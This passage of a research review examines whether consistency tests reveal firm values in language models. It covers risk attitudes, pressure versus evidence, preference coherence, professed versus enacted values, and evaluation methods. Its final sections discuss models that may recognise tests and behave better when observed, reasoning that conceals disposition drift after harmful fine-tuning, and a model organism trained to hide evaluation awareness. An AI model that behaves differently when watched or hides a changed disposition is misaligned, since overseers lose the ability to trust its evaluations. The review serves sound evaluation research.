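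The rule doesn't have to be about expected value. In three scenarios where models avoided risk, a bad result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, and the indifference point moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In three others, a bad result just meant a smaller number, such as less revenue, and the indifference point moved by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues think models answer steadily whenever a scenario leaves them with one clear rule to follow. But in some scenarios, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity. That instruction settles a question the scenario had left open, so a model has good reason to change its answer.

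The steady models could still have real values, because maximising expected value is itself an attitude to risk that a model could hold firmly. If so, that attitude should stay the same when the stakes are larger. In a second experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. It would accept about $9.2 million for sure over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Over the same range, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5% to about 15%. Growing caution may be sensible, since people show it too, but nobody could have predicted it from the near-zero spreads in the table.

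Another useful check is to change who bears the risk, which leaves the arithmetic the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's indifference point was 9.50 whether it played for itself, a human or another AI. Opus 5's was 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human, so it took fewer risks with someone else's tokens. Opus 5's sensitivity to the order of the options is still a fault. But Sol was one of the steadiest models, and ignoring whose tokens were at stake helped its stability scores.

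A consistent refusal may not reflect a firm value either. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. A tester who always put the gamble first could easily have mistaken the refusals for a principle.

### Answers that ignore reasons as well as pressure

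If a model holds a value firmly, its choices should withstand irrelevant pressure but still change when the relevant facts change. If a tester applies only pressure, the best score will go to a model that never changes its answers, even when the facts give it reason to.

Guo and Cui (2026) tested for both in *BeliefScope*. They wrote 36 families of scenarios, each about a proposition such as "The patient should receive antibiotics." Each scenario included relevant evidence, pressure from someone who wanted a particular answer, both, or neither. The matched control for the evidence was a remark that favored the same answer but gave no useful information, and the matched control for the pressure was a mention of the same person without any demand.

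The models gave a probability, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommendation on a five-level scale. For the last two, the measure is

effect = P(answer with the addition is closer to the favoured conclusion) − P(answer without it is closer).

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the answers moved the way the evidence or the person favoured:

| Model and answer | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
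|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, recommendation | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recommendation | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen's recommendations changed in response to pressure but not evidence, when they should have done the reverse. On average, Llama's recommendations hardly changed in response to either. If Guo and Cui had applied only pressure, Llama's recommendations would have looked admirably firm.

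An average effect near zero can also hide large changes in a model's recommendations. Evidence in favour of an action tended to make both models recommend it more strongly, but so did evidence against it, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. Guo and Cui therefore also measure absolute movement, which ignores direction. If pressure raises half of a model's probabilities by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10, the average effect is zero and the absolute movement is 10.

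This second measure revealed a false improvement in a third model, Gemma3-12B. An instruction to resist pressure reduced the average effect of pressure on its probabilities by 9 points out of 100, but increased the absolute movement by 6.7 points. Some answers had begun to move away from what the person wanted, and a model that does the opposite of what people demand is no firmer than one that obeys them.

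The experiment used small models and practical judgments rather than pure questions of value. Noise may also obscure some of the effects, since Llama gave the same choice in all three runs only 48.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Qwen. An unchanging answer may also reflect a strong value that outweighs a single piece of evidence. Researchers can test this by strengthening the evidence until the answer changes. If nothing relevant changes it, the test can't distinguish an absolute principle from a failure to read the case.

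A good test for the models that refused to trade on the insider tip under every wording would be to change the tip's source to a published press release. Trading on it would then normally be legal, so a model that still refused would probably be reacting to the scenario's resemblance to insider trading.

### Answers that would fit any case

An answer can also stay the same because it is too general to depend on the details. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of the 1,000 short cases in MORPH-1K. They then added material that shouldn't matter, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated old chat. They converted each list into a series of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were before and after the additions, with 1 as the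 highest possible score.

The averages were high, from 0.80 to 0.86, but Kilov and colleagues warn that a model producing "generic, template-like content" would score as perfectly invariant. A list such as "someone could be harmed, and trust is at stake" would fit almost any moral problem.

The team partly addressed this problem by also comparing each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which gave similarities of 0.57 to 0.69. A model that wrote the same list every time would score 1 on both related and unrelated cases, so the gap between its two scores would be zero. The smallest gap among the eight models was about 0.16, so their lists did depend on the case. The measure can detect a failure, too. The team also ran a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose lists after some additions were hardly more similar to the originals than lists for unrelated cases are.

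Knowing the highest score to expect would also help, since two lists generated separately for the same unaltered case won't be identical. If their similarity were 0.86, the additions would have had almost no effect on the best models, but if it were 0.95, the additions would have mattered. The number of features did change significantly for most models and additions. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change of format rather than content, but they can't rule out a moral shift that their measure is too coarse to detect.

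They consider invariance necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and think the test is better at finding failures than at certifying success. That is a sensible position for defenders of stability tests generally, since a model can fail because its values are weak but can pass for several reasons other than having firm values.

### Orderly comparisons that clash with each other

A model can answer every question of one kind correctly and still have no consistent ranking overall. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used to argue that models have coherent preferences, and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. In one ladder, a person spends ten minutes feeling anything from a faint flicker of contentment to greater happiness than ever before.

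Sixteen model configurations took part, some of them the same model with its reasoning turned on or off. When they compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Then they compared every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death, 20 times each. A model that prefers more happiness to less should choose the person over the alligator at least as often with each step up the ladder:

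p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

where p₁ to p₇ are the rates at which it chooses the seven steps over the alligator. Only 59.5% of the sequences met this condition. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, became less likely to choose the person's happiness at two of the six steps up.

Such a drop can mean that a model's preferences form a cycle, where it prefers a little happiness to the alligator, the alligator to great happiness, and great happiness to a little happiness. A tester who asked only about happiness, or only repeated one comparison with the alligator, would miss the cycle.

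However, the condition is very strict. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing sequence with rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If those were a model's true rates and each of the 20 runs were an independent draw, a perfectly coherent model would still fail about 60% of the time, because random variation would make at least one step appear to go down. The real experiment had less random variation, because it ran at temperature zero and most rates were close to 0 or 1. Repeating the experiment would show which drops recur.

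The models clearly respond to how good an outcome is, but not consistently enough to form the single ranking that a utility function requires. Defenders of coherent values can also cite the paper's other measures as evidence of this response. The best-fitting sequence without any drops explained 93.2% of the variation in the rates on average, and 77.2% of the sequences had a statistically significant trend. A formula based on a version's place on its ladder and the alternative it faced also predicted held-back choices. Given one comparison in which the model chose the ladder option and one in which it didn't, the formula correctly distinguished them 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps.

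Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning met the condition on 80.1% of sequences, more than any other configuration, but its average rates hardly rose from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Only 58.0% of its sequences had a significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. The condition forbids only a drop, so a flat sequence passes, and a model that chose the alligator every time, however happy the person would be, would get a perfect score. Such a model might hold a principled view that lives come before pleasures, or it might ignore the steps when it faces a different kind of good. Adding more extreme steps to the ladder, such as a lifetime of happiness, might show which.

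Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25.3% to 58.2% but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores also varied widely by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 68% for outcomes about lives and species and 38% for outcomes about personal freedom, so coherence on one subject is weak evidence of coherence on another.

### Steady answers to one kind of question

Asking a model the same question many times reveals its usual answer, but that answer may be inconsistent with its usual answer to a different question about the same preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much the person would pay for an item. They also asked how far the price of one of two offers would have to change before the person had no preference between them.

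Suppose that a model says the person would pay up to $300 for flight A and $360 for flight B, and both cost $250. By the model's own figures, B's price could rise by $60 before the person was indifferent. If the model answers $20 when asked directly, no single set of values for the flights fits both replies. Ford and colleagues write each reply as a sum:

reply = what the best-fitting values imply + persistent discrepancy + random error.

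Asking 15 times and averaging, as they did, reduces the random error but not the discrepancy. The two methods differed significantly in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1% to 12.5%, they clearly indicated preferences for opposite offers. Even the best-fitting values differed from the average replies by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant differences but the largest errors for hotels, which suggests that its replies varied too much for the test to detect many of the discrepancies.

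These models were estimating what someone else would pay, so the results don't directly concern the models' own values. People also give inconsistent prices when the question changes, and Ford and colleagues had no human group for comparison. But the same check is easy to apply to a model's own values. A tester who thinks a model trades privacy for convenience at a certain rate can ask for that rate in two ways and see whether the answers match.

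In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with values. They gave 35 model configurations 5,144 situations. For each situation, the models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own answers. The researchers then used software to calculate how much weight each kind of reply gave to ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence.

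GLM-4.7 gives an idea of the problem. Its ratings put stimulation and benevolence first, its choices put self-direction and benevolence first, and its own writing put security and achievement first. Across the configurations with enough data, the median correlation between a model's value rankings was:

| Kinds of reply compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and written answers | 0.50 |
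| Ratings and written answers | 0.43 |
| Standard questionnaire and written answers | 0.04 |

Written answers are harder to score, and unreliable scores lower any correlation. The main scoring software found no value in nearly half of them. Chetvergov and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that the evidence doesn't support a single profile for each model, not that it rules one out. A separate test avoided the scoring software by checking whether models chose the responses they had rated higher. In 10 of the 17 configurations where the team could make this comparison, a model's ratings reliably predicted its choices across all four sets of situations.

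The most consistent result was that models preferred their own written answers to the prepared responses. The team showed a model its own answer beside a prepared one and scored the comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared response in both, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers. The median configuration averaged 0.79, which means it chose its own answer in both orders at least 79% of the time.

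If a model's answer expressed its values, we would expect the model to prefer that answer to a prepared one, so defenders can reasonably cite this preference as support. But we would expect the same preference if the model liked its own style, or if its answer was simply more detailed. A fairer test would pair the model's answer with one that another model wrote for the same situation. A tester could also rewrite the model's answer to recommend the opposite in the same style, and check which version the model preferred.

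The order of the options influenced choices in all 18 configurations where the team could test for it. On average, the bias toward one position was small, but in some models it moved the rate by more than 10 percentage points. Counting an order-dependent choice as zero keeps this bias from being mistaken for a preference between the options.

### Professed values and action

Questionnaires may be a poor guide to a model's decisions even when its answers to them are steady. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values. The models also chose what to advise in 3,000 situations from Reddit, where each option reflected a different one of those values. Five rewordings of the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3% and the choices by 2.5%, so both tests were fairly stable. Yet the correlation between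 the questionnaire scores and the choices was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests.

With only ten values to compare, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. So the gap between what models say they value and what they choose could be smaller than it appears, and these data can't show that it is larger than the gap in people.

The choices were also almost identical from model to model, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that models share a stable set of values, but some options may also have been better advice than others. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote one option to express each value, and a suggestion based on power or pleasure may often be a bad idea for someone with trouble at work. The average human choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the models', which fits this explanation. A tester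 could separate the two explanations by having people rate how sensible each option is and then comparing options with equal ratings.

A stronger test of whether a preference guides conduct is to make something the model favours depend on its work. As noted earlier, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found no general improvement when a favoured outcome was at stake, but the models might already have been doing their best. As a control, the researchers urged the models to try hard. Judges preferred the resulting work in 76.8% of the decided comparisons, so the models had room to improve. With a favoured outcome at stake, the figure was 51.2%, no different from chance.

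The same seven models had very orderly preferences, and rankings fitted to their choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. When success would fund something harmful, their work got worse, and judges preferred it in only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when no cause was at stake. So at least one strong aversion affected their writing, but finer preferences, such as those between two countries or two policies, did not.

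Some evidence supports relying on stated preferences. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. The number of times a model tried correlated with how much it said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result is compatible with that of the essay experiment, because persisting with a payment is much closer to the stated preference than writing a better essay is. Together, the two experiments suggest that a preference has to be tested on the kind of action it is meant to predict.

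### Reasoning that conceals a change

A model's answers can stay the same after further training has changed the inclinations behind them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful, and then asked questions such as whether the model would accept being stopped or whether it would take more resources than its task needed.

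When up to three-quarters of the training data was harmful advice, the model answered no differently from a copy trained only on correct advice. By the standards of a fine-tuning test, its values had held. But readings of its activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched off its reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, gave changed answers from the start.

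A tester should run the same questions with reasoning on and off, and be wary of calling a value firm if it holds in only one setting, because companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. It could be argued that the answers given after reasoning are the ones that count, since reasoning is where the model applies its values. Kaplan found no sign that the reasoning was hiding bad intentions, as it was about as well aligned as the answers. However, filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text also seemed to conceal some of the change, roughly half as much as real reasoning did. That estimate is less certain, but if it is right, part of the steadiness does not come from weighing reasons.

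### Models that recognise a test

All the rewordings of a test question may still read like a test question. If a model recognises this and answers the way it thinks testers want, its answers will be consistent but won't show what it would do elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

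Models seem to have the information they would need to recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and trained simple classifiers on their activations to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifiers ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model. However, a classifier can pick up on differences that the model never uses, so this doesn't show that recognizing a test changes the models' answers.

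One way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to search its reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) improves on this by comparing how often such remarks appear in tests and in real use. For most of Beam's safety tests, the rate was close to that for ordinary prompts. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Researchers need a way to detect when a model judges that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a recognisable marker in its answers when it classifies a prompt as a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. Researchers can use the marker to check whether a method for detecting unspoken awareness works. The paper also reports that models which state that they are being tested often behave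 more safely, so awareness could well make a value look firmer than it is.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is limited. In Kaplan's experiment, answers to the most test-like questions shifted as much after training as answers to the others, though he calls test recognition the blind spot of every method that relies on behaviour. He also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remark that it is being tested has little effect on what it then does. For a test of values, the most direct check would be to present the same choice in two sets of prompts, one written like a questionnaire and one adapted from real requests, and to reword the prompts in each set. If the choice is steady within each set but differs between them, the low flip rate describes how the model answers questionnaires.
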